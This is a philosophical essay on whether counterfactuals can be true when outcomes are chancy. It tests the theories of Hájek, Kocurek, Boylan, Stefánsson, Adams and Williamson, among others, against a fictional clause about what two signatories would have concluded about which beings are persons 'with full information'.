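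The account explains why agglomeration holds. If C and D each have a conditional chance of 1, then so does "C and D". This isn't true of any lower number, as the biased coin shows. The account also allows for counterfactuals that mention chances. "If someone had tossed this fair coin, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of heads" is true because the conditional chance of heads was 0.5.

For the stewards, *t* would be some time before the trader or the letter could have reached Ada and Ben. They no longer have to ask whether w1 or w2 is closer to the actual world. The trader and the letter each had some chance of reaching the pair, and each would have given them some chance of accepting the hive's members as persons. Together, these give an overall chance of acceptance, perhaps 0.7. The figure would be hard to discover, but it at least depends on facts about the actual world, such as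 the trade routes and Ada's temper. If it is strictly between 0 and 1, though, "they would have accepted the hive" and "they would not have accepted the hive" are both false.

This standard is so demanding that it makes "if you had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" false, because the chance that a dropped cup will fall is slightly less than 1. Hájek accepts this and tries to explain why we think otherwise. He says that the sentence is approximately true, because the conditional chance is approximately 1. Similarly, people say that France is hexagonal, and may even think this is true, although its shape is only roughly a hexagon. In the draft he described our mistake as a rounding error, in which we treat a very high chance as a certainty. He thought that we can reasonably assert such counterfactuals because a more careful version is true, such as "if I were to jump, it is very likely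 that I would come down".

The two works differ on closeness to truth. In the draft, Hájek denied that truth comes in degrees and said that for counterfactuals "a miss is as good as a mile". In the 2025 paper, he counts making sense of closeness to truth as an advantage of his account. The later view seems better for the stewards, who need to be able to say that the sentence about the settlers is much closer to the truth than the one about the hive.

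Being close to true isn't always good enough. If 98 people came to a party, we shouldn't say that exactly 100 did. Someone who says "if I had bought a lottery ticket, it would have lost" will usually take it back when reminded that one ticket in a million wins. So a near-certainty that is fine in conversation may not be good enough in a dispute over who owns a region, where the losing side has good reason to insist on precision.

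### Ways to make the cup fall

Most philosophers want "the cup would have fallen" to be true. According to Hájek, Hannes Leitgeb also bases counterfactuals on conditional chance, but requires only that the chance be very high, with the context determining how high. The claim about the cup then easily counts as true. The drawback is that agglomeration fails. If the threshold is 0.99, it is true of each toss of the biased coin that it would have landed heads, but false that they all would have. Hájek's argument about the 100 million tosses was meant to show that this drawback is too serious to accept. In 2025 he is less insistent, and concedes that Leitgeb's version has many of the same benefits without the scepticism.

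Others try to keep similarity but change what counts towards it. Lewis saw that chance caused trouble for his ranking. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, illustrates the problem with the example of a man who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. If the laws involve chance, he could throw himself off the cliff and a series of lucky accidents could put everything back as it was, though this is extremely unlikely. A world where this happens breaks no laws and matches the actual world almost perfectly. Lewis's ranking would therefore place it among the closest worlds, and it would be true that if the man had thrown himself off the cliff, he would have played football the next day.

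Lewis responded that remarkable coincidences, which he called quasi-miracles, make a world less similar to ours even when they break no laws. John Hawthorne objected with the example of a monkey whose brain is in a state that gives it a 20 per cent chance of typing a readable dissertation. If a monkey's typing a dissertation is remarkable, every world where it does so is less similar to ours than the worlds where it types junk. Lewis's view then implies that the monkey would have typed junk, despite the 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't.

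Williams replaces remarkable events with atypical ones, and uses the mathematical theory of randomness to identify them. All sequences of a given length from a fair coin are equally likely, but most look random, unlike a long run of heads. Worlds with such atypical outcomes are further away, so if someone had tossed a fair coin ten million times, it would not have landed heads every time.

Hájek's answer uses agglomeration again. He imagines the universe divided into a huge number of small regions. On Williams's account, if Hájek had blinked at a moment when he didn't, nothing atypical would have happened in the first region, or the second, and so on for all of them. It follows by agglomeration that if he had blinked, nothing atypical would have happened anywhere in the universe. But a universe that large with no atypical events would be very atypical. Even if Williams can meet this objection,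 typicality is unlikely to help with the hive. It rules out freak events, such as the cup flying off sideways, but it is ordinary for Ada to read a letter when she is tired or for Ben to remember one argument before another.

A third group thinks that the truth of a counterfactual depends on which possibilities are relevant in the conversation. Alexander Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?* (2022), lists Karen Lewis's *Elusive Counterfactuals* (2016) among the replies of this kind. On this view, "if I had jumped, I would have come down" is true in an ordinary conversation, where nobody is thinking about quantum mechanics. Once someone mentions the chance of not coming down, the context changes and the same sentence is no longer true.

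In the draft, Hájek compares this with a sentence that clearly does depend on context. At the start of a party, someone says that all the beer is in the fridge, meaning the beer they bought that afternoon. Later the guests discuss all the beer in the world. The speaker can't now say that all the beer is in the fridge, but can still insist that the earlier remark was true. Hájek thinks that when people learn about the chance of not coming down after a jump, by contrast, they take back what they said earlier, because the chance was there before anyone mentioned it.

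People may not all react as Hájek expects, and a defender of contextualism could say that they retract too much. But Hájek also points out that, if contextualism is right, it is very easy to make a counterfactual false. That would be awkward in a dispute, because anyone who didn't want the settlers to have the region could mention the possibility of Ada's stroke, and the sentence in the settlers' favour would stop being true.

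Hugh Mellor rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *Chances and Conditionals*, a talk about Hájek's projected book, he denies that chances make counterfactuals false. He argues that a coin can have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads even if some hidden feature of the situation determines how it would land. Even without such a feature, he adds, a counterfactual can be "safe", meaning that it would never lead us from a truth to a falsehood, and for some values of the chance we can know that it is. Hájek's point about unspecific antecedents applies to the first claim, because a hidden feature helps only if "you tossed the coin" specifies which hidden feature the toss would have had. In reply to the second claim, Hájek would ask what makes the counterfactual safe when nothing determines the outcome. Some philosophers answer that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which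 he finds mysterious.

### Unsettled rather than false

Kocurek grants that chance is everywhere but denies that most counterfactuals are false. He thinks the sceptic confuses being false with not being settled, where a claim is settled if its chance of being true is 1.

Kocurek compares counterfactuals with claims about the future. "The coin will land heads, and there's a chance it won't" sounds wrong, and nobody could be certain of both parts. But a chance that the coin won't land heads doesn't imply that it won't. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't land tails either. Kocurek thinks the sceptic makes this mistake about "would". We can't be certain both that the coin would have landed heads and that it could have landed tails, but it doesn't follow that the first is false whenever the second is true. Most counterfactuals are therefore unsettled in the same way as most claims about tomorrow,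 and many may be true.

He also has evidence against the idea that "would" means "would with a chance of 1". Compare two sentences about a fair coin that nobody tossed:

- If someone had tossed it a billion times, it would have landed heads at least once.
- If someone had tossed it a billion times, it would have had a 100 per cent chance of landing heads at least once.

We should be almost certain of the first and should reject the second, because there is a tiny chance that every toss would land tails. But on Hájek's condition, the two must be either both true or both false. Hájek could say that our confidence in the first sentence is really confidence that it is approximately true. Kocurek considers a similar reply, that English speakers are widely mistaken about such sentences, and says it would need further evidence. That demand seems fair, since Hájek himself relies on people's judgments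 when he discusses Rome and Baghdad.

Hájek again uses "might" to answer the view that such counterfactuals lack a truth value. It is plainly true that the coin might have landed tails, so he concludes that it is plainly false, not indeterminate, that it would have landed heads. This won't persuade Kocurek, whose theory rejects duality. Kocurek does report another of Hájek's replies, and accepts that it identifies a real difference between counterfactuals and claims about the future. When the coin lands, everyone can see who was right about the future, whereas an untossed coin never lands. Kocurek doubts that this makes the counterfactual false, though it does limit how much his view can help the stewards. If they wait until tomorrow, they will learn whether it rains, but waiting will not settle what Ada and Ben would have concluded.

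Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Kocurek on chance and would*, finds a flaw in one way of stating the sceptic's argument. If someone had tossed the coin and it had landed heads, there would have been a chance of tails, but the coin would still have landed heads. So the fact that there would have been a chance of tails can't make "it would have landed heads" false. Schwarz still finds the sceptical argument tempting, and suggests that Hájek start from the actual chance of tails given a toss. Hájek's 2025 condition does this, and it handles the example correctly, because the chance of heads given a toss that lands heads is 1. In a reply below the post, the commenter, evidently Kocurek, says that his diagnosis is the same for either version.

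In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan argues that if we accept Hájek's conclusion, we must also give up most of what we think we know about the future. Suppose a plate has just slipped out of someone's hand. An onlooker knows that it will smash, but doesn't know which hand it slipped from.

1. Since she knows that it will smash, she knows that either it didn't slip from the left hand or it will smash.
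2. For all she knows, it did slip from the left hand. So she knows that if it slipped from the left hand, it will smash. In the same way, someone who knows that a card is a club or a heart, and doesn't know that it is a club, can conclude that if it isn't a club, it's a heart.
3. But there is a tiny chance that a plate dropped from the left hand won't smash. If tiny chances make "would" sentences false, they should make this "if" sentence false too, because "if it's dropped it will smash, but there's a chance it won't" sounds just as bad. Nobody can know something false.

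So the onlooker doesn't know that the plate will smash, and hardly anyone knows anything about the future. Boylan thinks we should reject scepticism about counterfactuals rather than accept this conclusion.

A sceptic could reply that "if the plate is dropped, it will smash" and "if the plate had been dropped, it would have smashed" work differently, so chance undermines only the second. Boylan has two further arguments that connect them. It would be odd, for example, to claim to know that the plate will smash if someone drops it, but not whether it would smash if someone were to drop it. He admits that there are exceptions. A detective may know that either the butler or the gardener will try to kill the Count, and so know that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will. If the butler does try, it doesn't follow that the gardener would have tried otherwise, since the gardener may be harmless.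 Boylan restricts his principles to exclude cases like this, where only the detective's evidence connects the two suspects.

If Boylan is right, doubts about what Ada and Ben would have said about the settlers deserve no more attention than doubts about whether a falling plate will smash. But this only helps when the chance of one outcome is very high, because we don't think we know how a fair coin will land in the way we think we know that the plate will smash.

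### A hundred steps of reflection

When the conditional chance is close to 1, Leitgeb calls the counterfactual true, Boylan thinks we can often know it, and Hájek calls it approximately true. So the sceptics and their opponents all treat it as reasonable to assert. A steward may therefore not need to decide who is right, provided that the chance of one conclusion is close to 1.

A falling cup has very little opportunity to do anything else, but reflection takes longer and has more chances to go differently. Suppose that thinking through the question of the hive takes a hundred steps, such as taking in a new fact or deciding whether an argument works, and that at each step Ada and Ben have a 0.99 chance of staying on course, meaning that they continue along the line of thought that was most likely from the start. The chance that they stay on course throughout is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so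 they will probably leave it at some point.

| Chance of staying on course at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably two people keep to a line of thought. But they show why a drafter can't assume that more reflection makes the answer more definite. Ada and Ben presumably asked for reflection because they wanted a better judgment than their first reaction. Their first reaction to the hive may have been quite predictable, though, and their thinking could go a different way at every further step.

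The problem remains if we lower the bar for "would". Suppose the bar is 0.95 and Ada and Ben have a 0.99 chance of staying on course at each step. Then it is true of each step that they would have stayed on course there, but it isn't true that they would have stayed on course the whole way. A steward who checked each step separately and found it safe could easily miss this.

But leaving the course need not change the conclusion, because two people can take different routes through the same arguments and end up agreeing. If half of the departures lead to the same conclusion, the chance of that conclusion rises from 0.37 to about 0.68, and if nine in ten do, it rises to about 0.94. Ada and Ben may also notice their mistakes. If they have an even chance of getting back on course at each step when they are off it, the chance that they are on course after a hundred steps is about 0.98, and that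 chance stays about the same however much longer they continue.

So the length of the reflection doesn't matter if nearly all the courses it could take lead to the same conclusion. That is plausible for the settlers, because it is hard to think of a line of thought that would have led Ada and Ben to deny that they were persons. With the hive, a thought about the shared memory could send them towards one conclusion, and a thought about the separate bodies towards the other. If they would seldom have changed direction after either thought, the stewards' question is much more like asking how a coin would have landed than whether a cup would have fallen.

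## What could make it true that a person would have decided one way?

If Ada and Ben would have accepted the hive, it seems that something must make this true. Sixteenth-century theologians argued about the same problem when they asked whether God knows what people would freely have done in situations that never arose. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1977) asks whether even God knows if President Kennedy would have bombed North Vietnam had he not been shot.

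### David at Keilah

In the 1580s Jesuits and Dominicans argued about how God could control history if human choices are free, meaning that nothing determines them in advance. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and brings about situations in which people will freely do what he has planned. The Jesuits called this knowledge "middle knowledge" because they placed it between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and his knowledge of what is actual.

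The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the first book of Samuel. David is staying in the city of Keilah when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it and capture him. He consults God through an ephod, apparently an instrument of divination that gave yes-or-no answers. He asks whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. Both answers are yes, so David leaves, and neither thing happens. As plain predictions, the answers would have been false. The Jesuits read them as counterfactuals: if David had stayed, Saul would have besieged the city, and if Saul had besieged it, its men would have surrendered David.

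Adams doubts that either counterfactual was ever true, because he can't find anything that would have made them true. A prediction can be true because the event later happens, but there was no siege. If Saul was free, no law of nature would have made him besiege the city. Saul did intend to besiege it, and perhaps the men of Keilah really were cowards. But people can change their intentions, fail to act on them or act out of character. These facts support only the claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city. That was enough for David to act on, but the Jesuits held that God knows what would definitely have happened. Philosophers now call Adams's argument the grounding objection.

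Similarity between possible worlds doesn't make it true that a person would have decided one way. Saul's character may be more like his actual character in worlds where he besieges the city than in worlds where he doesn't. But if we let that settle what he would have done, we contradict our belief that he might have acted out of character. Adams thinks that appealing to similarity only restates grounds we have already found inadequate.

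Molina thought God's mind was so perfect that it could know with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Another Jesuit, Francisco Suárez, objected that not even God can understand more about a thing than there is to understand. He suggested that each possible person has, for each situation, either the property of being someone who would do a certain thing or the property of being someone who would refrain, and that nothing else explains which one they have. Adams has no idea what such a property would be, but he admits that it is very hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

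### Plantinga's reply

Alvin Plantinga, who had revived the theory in the 1970s, gave Adams two answers. They concern whether Curley, a fictional mayor of Boston, would freely have accepted a bribe of $35,000.

Plantinga first questions whether every truth needs a ground. He says it isn't clear what grounds the truth that a piece of chalk is three inches long, and finds it "much clearer" that some counterfactuals about free choices are at least possibly true. A blog post, *Why Molinists Don't Know What They're Talking About* (2005), replies that the sentence about the chalk is true because the chalk is three inches long. If nobody offered Curley the bribe, there is no acceptance to make it true that he would have taken it. Even if Plantinga is right that truths can lack grounds, this doesn't help the stewards much. They need to know which of two opposite counterfactuals is true, and he has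 argued only that such counterfactuals can be true.

His second answer is that if a ground is needed, it is the fact that Curley is such that he would have taken the bribe. In *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*, Guleserian (2008) takes this literally and argues that such a fact, together with Curley's situation, would determine what he does, so he wouldn't be free. In *Molinism*, Climenhaga and Rubio also conclude that people would not be free if such counterfactuals were true and God used them in deciding what to create. In *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, Rubio (2024) argues that middle knowledge threatens God's providence even on assumptions that favour it.

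The stewards could tolerate the loss of freedom, because their clause doesn't require Ada and Ben to reach their conclusion freely. But they still need to know what about Ada makes it true that she would have accepted the hive. Saying that she "is such that she would have accepted it" only repeats the claim.

### Ada's character

Adams is least comfortable with ordinary cases. If he had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would surely have sold it to him. The butcher had the usual habits of his trade and no motive to refuse. Adams considers three explanations. The first is that the butcher would only probably have sold the meat, and we ignore the minute chance of a refusal. The second is that the butcher's character would have caused him to sell it. The third is that his character made the sale certain without causing it. Adams rejects the third because he can't see what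 making something certain would be if it isn't causing it, but he isn't altogether happy with the other two.

The settlers are a case of this kind. Ada already believed that human beings are persons, and she had no motive to make an exception. In such cases a counterfactual can be a roundabout way of describing what someone actually thinks. The same blog post gives the example of medieval theologians, who debated whether God would have become incarnate if Adam and Eve had not sinned. For Duns Scotus, this was a way of discussing the order of God's actual purposes. Similarly, "Ada would have counted the settlers as persons" mainly describes beliefs Ada held when she signed.

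A person's settled views can also determine what they would have decided about cases they never considered. Suppose Ada often wrote that appearance has no bearing on whether someone is a person, and suppose the newcomers are like human beings except that they have tails. She never thought about tails, but she would only have had to apply a view she already held. Past decisions can work in the same way. Adams agrees with Plantinga that if Curley took a bribe of $35,000, he would also have taken one of $36,000. Adams thinks this is true partly because Curley did take a bribe, and the extra $1,000 would not have made him less likely to. Similarly, if Ada and Ben had once admitted a hive of forty members, the stewards could be confident that they would have admitted a hive of forty-one.

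But Ada never considered hives. Suppose the stewards do find a copy of the burnt letters, and learn that she thought anyone who can be wronged separately from others is a person. Even this apparently settled view doesn't decide the case. When someone robs one member of the hive, all the members remember being robbed, and it is unclear whether the thief has wronged one of them or all of them. Because everyone Ada knew had their own memories, she never had to decide what counted as being wronged separately. She would have had to form a new view to apply her principle to the hive.

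Her character might still make one view more likely. If she usually gave strangers the benefit of the doubt, the stewards can say that she would probably have accepted the hive. They can't say that she certainly would have, because generous people sometimes refuse, and nothing she had already decided rules out a refusal here.

There may not even be a definite probability that a person would have decided one way. Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie, and that God repeatedly resets the universe to the moment before she chooses. If she lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, it looks as though the chance of a lie is about 30 per cent. Van Inwagen expects the proportion to settle like this. In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak objects that this assumes there was already a definite chance. Without that assumption, Alice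 might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie ninety times, tell the truth nine hundred times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

Buchak claims only that someone who believes in undetermined free choices can hold that they lack chances, not that they actually do. If Ada makes a choice of this kind when she forms a view about the hive, there may be no figure such as 0.7 for the stewards to estimate, though there may well be one if her thinking is an ordinary physical process.

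### Ada's brain

Suppose that Ada's thinking is deterministic as well as physical. The stewards have a complete record of her brain on the day she signed, and a machine that can compute what her brain would do next. It might seem that they need only add the information about the hive to the machine's input and read off her answer.

But determinism gives a result only from a definite starting point, as with the untossed coin. The stewards would have to tell the machine whether the news comes from the trader or in the letter, which words Ada hears, how well she slept, and what Ben says when she looks up. Even ten such details with two options each give 1,024 starting points, and nothing in the clause or in Ada's actual history determines which one to use.

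Determinism guarantees an answer from each starting point. If every reasonable way of telling Ada about the hive leads to the same conclusion, the stewards can say she would have concluded it. They would expect that result for the settlers. If the machine's answers about the hive differ with how she is told, the clause still has no verdict. A better machine wouldn't help, because this one's prediction for each case is already correct.

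### Facts that nothing else explains

So far the stewards have looked for a ground in ordinary facts about Ada and her surroundings. They could instead say there is simply a further fact about what she would have concluded, much as Suárez thought. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) defends this view to answer Hájek's argument that chance and unspecific antecedents make most counterfactuals false. He calls these further facts counterfacts, and holds that they are part of the fundamental structure of reality and that ordinary facts don't entail them.

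His formal model uses pairs of worlds. The first world in a pair represents how things actually are, and the second how they would have been if A had been true. The first decides whether ordinary statements are true, and the second decides counterfactuals with the antecedent A. The same first world can belong to several pairs. Let *w* be the actual world, and recall that Ada and Ben accept the hive in w1, where the trader tells them about it, and refuse it in w2, where they read a letter. Stefánsson's model allows both of these possibilities:

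- ⟨*w*, w1⟩, in which they would have accepted the hive.
- ⟨*w*, w2⟩, in which they would have refused it.

Every letter, brain cell and chance event that actually occurred is the same in both, and they differ only in what would have happened. Stefánsson therefore has to reject Humean supervenience, the thesis that any difference in what is possible, or in what would have happened, requires some difference in the ordinary facts.

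Counterfacts would settle every case, including details that an antecedent leaves out. Even if Stefánsson's partner didn't drop a plate, there would still be a fact about how she would have dropped it, and so about whether she would have caught it with her other hand. Stefánsson accepts that many people will find this implausible. For the stewards, there would be a fact about whether Ada and Ben would have heard from the trader or read the letter, and about what they would then have concluded.

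In *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, Rieger (2017) argues against such facts with an old joke. A boy on his first date has been told to talk about food, family and philosophy. The girl doesn't like potato pancakes and has no sister, so he asks, "If you had a sister, would she like potato pancakes?" Rieger thinks this is funny because we find the idea of a fact about the tastes of a sister who never existed absurd. Ada did exist, and we can infer a good deal about what she would have said from her actual beliefs. But she would have had to form a view about the hive, and that view is as imaginary as the sister's taste in pancakes.

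Todd and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on our sense of humour, in which nobody flips any of a hundred identical coins. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, some would presumably have landed heads and others tails, though nothing about the coins or anything else explains the difference. Physics would also be radically incomplete, since it includes no such facts. Stefánsson anticipates part of this, pointing out that quantum mechanics, on one popular reading, already includes basic facts about what is possible, so he is not too worried about adding more. But physicists have a reason to accept those facts, which help to explain experimental results. We don't need counterfacts to explain the result of any experiment.

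Hájek has replied to Stefánsson. One of his main objections is that counterfacts are extravagant. There would have to be a fact about exactly how many heads a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it 1,000 times, and a similar fact for every other antecedent. A defender could answer that Hájek's own account uses a vast number of conditional chances. That answer has some force, but we can at least test claims about chances by tossing coins.

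Hájek's other main objection is that counterfacts lead to a worse scepticism than his own. He says that "the plate would have fallen" is false but very nearly true, and that we can know how likely the fall was. But if a counterfact makes the sentence true, we need some reason to think the counterfact is the one we expect. Someone could agree that dropped plates fall but insist that the plates nobody dropped would all have flown off sideways, and we couldn't show them a single undropped plate that would have fallen.

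Stefánsson's answer is that our confidence in a counterfactual should match our estimate of the conditional chance, a principle he adapts from the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

Cr(if A, would C) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Cr(CH<sub>i</sub>) × Ch<sub>i</sub>(C | A)

Cr is a person's degree of confidence. Each CH<sub>i</sub> is a hypothesis about the chances, and Ch<sub>i</sub>(C | A) is the chance of C given A according to that hypothesis. Suppose the stewards think Ada and Ben's chance of accepting the hive is equally likely to have been 0.9 or 0.5. The stewards' confidence that the pair would have accepted it should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. By this rule, watching similar plates fall should make us very confident that an undropped plate would have fallen, and the person who disagrees is being unreasonable.

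The rule is a sensible guide to how confident we should be, but it doesn't explain why counterfacts should be in line with chances. Stefánsson concedes that his formal explanation of the link may be unsatisfying. We also can't check the link by counting outcomes, because a plate that was never dropped has no outcome to count.

Khoo (2021) also objects that if there were facts of this sort, we wouldn't know them, so we wouldn't know whether regret is fitting in cases where we clearly do know. Suppose the stewards turn the hive away without reading Ada's letters, and the letters strongly favoured admitting it. They plainly have something to regret. If their regret were fitting only when Ada would in fact have said yes, they could never be sure it was fitting.

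Even if Stefánsson is right, his rule limits what the stewards can learn, because all their evidence about the counterfact comes through their evidence about the chance. Once they know that the chance of acceptance was 0.7, they should be 70 per cent confident, and they can learn nothing more about the counterfact from the archive. The God of the Jesuits could tell whether the actual situation was ⟨*w*, w1⟩ or ⟨*w*, w2⟩, and David could ask him, but the stewards have no way to ask.

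## Could anyone have full information?

Ada and Ben's clause refers to what they would have concluded "with full information". Philosophers usually mean much more by this than a trader could tell the pair, which is only some of the facts about the hive. The stewards have so far assumed that a trader or a letter could supply full information. If nobody could have it, the antecedent is not true in any possible world, including w1 and w2.

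### What the information includes

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirement grew. It starts from what someone would want if they knew all about the thing itself, as with the glass of bleach. To choose well, they also need to know about the alternatives. They may not understand what they learn, so we have to imagine them more intelligent. Shemmer thinks that even full descriptions of two films won't settle which one to see, because only someone who has seen both knows how each affects them. By the end, the question is what a person would want if they knew about every life open to them, understood it all, had lived all of those lives, and reasoned faultlessly about means and ends.

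Another item for the list is logical omniscience, which Muehlhauser and Williamson mention. It means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. That is a lot to ask of Ada, since any belief has infinitely many consequences, but some of them could matter. For example, her view about who can be wronged separately, combined with her other beliefs, might imply that the hive's members can't be, by a fifty-step proof she would never have found. *On the limits of idealized values* lists vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts separately from access to them. Ada may know that the hive's members remember each other's toothaches without having any idea what that is like.

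An obvious way to shorten the list is to require only the relevant information. Baker explains in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* why some philosophers can't do this. They want to explain what anyone has reason to do by what a fully informed person would choose, but they would have to select that person's information by its bearing on what there is reason to do, which is what they are trying to explain. The stewards aren't offering a theory of reasons, so they can appeal to relevance. But they would have to decide, for example, whether the way the hive's members reproduce bears on whether they are persons, and this is part of what Ada and Ben reserved for themselves.

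### Living every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that it is unworkable to define a person's good as what they would want with full information. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, his case rests on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

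Suppose Ada has to live both as a member of the hive and as a hermit who has never shared a thought with anyone. If she lives in the hive first and remembers it, she will not learn what solitude is like for someone who has known nothing else. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before she begins the next and regains all her memories at the end. Sobel considers this amnesia model the most plausible, but he finds two faults in it. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different perspective may be very unlike living it, so she may still be unable to judge it. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Ada to speak for her could stay sane through all this.

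Sobel has two further objections. First, a person's outlook changes with age, so Ada fully informed at thirty may disagree with Ada fully informed at sixty, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. Second, someone who has got used to perfection may see her actual self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead. The stewards should worry about a version of this second problem, because an Ada with a vastly enlarged mind might set the standard for persons so high that the hive and the settlers would fail to meet it, and perhaps Ben would too.

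It isn't clear that the amnesia model needs to be as accurate as Sobel wants. People compare this summer's holiday with last summer's from memory, and we don't usually think the comparison is worthless. But under a theory that defines a person's good as whatever the fully informed person wants, a slightly distorted verdict can't count as nearly right, because there is no other standard to measure it against. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this point to defend coherent extrapolated volition. They see it as a way of finding out what people value, not a definition of it, so some inaccuracy is tolerable. They consider simulating many versions of a person, from different ages and along different paths, and having them vote and trade as a parliament. They think this escapes all of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. But it gives up on full information, since no member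 of the parliament has had all the experiences.

Ada and Ben's clause is closer to a definition, because it makes their conclusion settle the dispute. But it asks for a judgment about who is a person, and one probably doesn't have to live someone's life to judge whether they are a person. Sighted people count blind people as persons without having been blind. So Sobel's argument is a bigger problem for Rawls and Railton than for the stewards, unless the stewards insist on the word "full".

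### An advisor with no point of view

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the fully informed judge is herself problematic. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains the problem by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream has the same tastes whichever they eat, and can use those tastes to compare them. But choosing between becoming attentive and sympathetic and staying stubbornly insensitive to other people determines which sensibilities the person will have. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change to fit each life, and would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

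Shemmer takes Sobel and Rosati to have shown that full information is incoherent, because comparing the lives would mean occupying conflicting points of view at the same time. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that a fully informed advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin seems to be right, since an advisor could take up the points of view one after another, and our failure to imagine how she would then choose doesn't prove that she couldn't. But the difficulty is still a problem for the stewards, because if the advisor keeps so little of Ada's outlook, what they know about Ada hardly helps them predict what the advisor would say.

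Rosati also argued that a person may have no reason to care what such an advisor wants. The advisor needs empathy to understand how it feels to be treated bluntly, and a person without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of someone who has it. She made the related objection that these theories identify people with their current motives and overlook their ideals about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies by counting such ideals among a person's motives. If Ada had always wished she were less suspicious of strangers, for example, a more sympathetic advisor could represent her better than her everyday reactions do.

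Baker tries to show that a fully informed agent is strictly impossible, by a different route:

1. If someone is already certain that she will do a thing, and her certainty doesn't come from deliberating about it, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything she will do, and not because she has deliberated about it.
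4. So no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

If Ada knows from the state of her brain and the laws of nature that she will give the region to the hive, it is hard to see what she could still be deciding. The clause requires both full information and reflection, so it seems to require that she know what she will decide while still deciding it, which is impossible.

Baker's argument is about deciding what to do, and he grants that narrower theories such as Railton's might be defended by saying that people can ignore irrelevant information. The stewards could try the same defence. Teachers marking essays ignore what they know about their students' taste in music, because it has nothing to do with how good the essays are. Ada could likewise ignore what she knows about her own future verdict, if there is already a right answer about the hive. This defence isn't available if her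 verdict is what makes the answer right.

### When the antecedent is impossible

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds, and Ada and Ben could not have had full information. Then any claim about what they would have concluded with it is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. Lewis's theory makes all counterpossibles vacuously true, and so does Stalnaker's, because his selection function then returns the absurd world, where everything is true. On both theories, it is true that Ada would have said yes to the hive, that she would have said no, and that she would have counted the river as a person. The stewards must then let everything in if the agreement admits everyone the signatories would have accepted, and keep everything out if it excludes everyone they would have refused.

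The counterfactual is vacuous only if full information is impossible in the strongest sense. Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles* gives the example "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." The universe could have been lifeless, so this is an ordinary, false counterfactual. Similarly, even if Ada's brain is too small for full information, she may have a large enough one in some distant possible world with different laws of nature, provided a being with such a brain could still be Ada. The counterfactual about her is then not vacuous, but it may well be tied. David Velleman objected to full-information theories on the grounds that a person would need a significantly different psychology to know everything, and that many different alterations might make this possible, with different results. The clause doesn't specify which alteration Ada is to undergo.

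Many philosophers find it hard to believe that all counterpossibles are true. Williamson defends the view with an argument about what a counterfactual's truth can depend on:

1. Whether "if A, would C" is true depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever C is. So all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents have the same truth value.
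3. "If A, would A" is always true. So all the others are true as well.

He also points out that mathematicians rely on opposite counterpossibles. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, p. The product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, written p!, would then be divisible by every prime. No prime would divide p! + 1, so p! + 1 would be prime. But it would also be larger than p, so it would not be prime. The proof needs both conclusions, because the contradiction between them shows that there is no largest prime.

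The best evidence on the other side comes from examples such as one by Daniel Nolan, who asks whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if the philosopher Hobbes had secretly squared the circle. Squaring the circle is impossible, so on the orthodox view it is true that they would have cared, which certainly sounds false. Williamson attributes this reaction to a simple rule: once people have accepted "if A, would not C", they reject "if A, would C". The rule is reliable whenever A is possible, so we go on using it when A is impossible. He compares the sentence "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which we want to call false because we think that every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs. Since there are no dolphins in Oxford, both sentences are true on the standard account of "every".

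The explanation is plausible, but it shows only that we might judge Nolan's sentence false even if it were true. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) answer Williamson's objections in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* and defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Williamson also favours orthodoxy partly because it lets us define necessity using counterfactuals. Torza (2026) argues in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* that this definition clashes with Williamson's view that people assess a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and then assessing its consequent. Torza says that combining the two, as Williamson intends, would trivialize our judgments about necessity and possibility.

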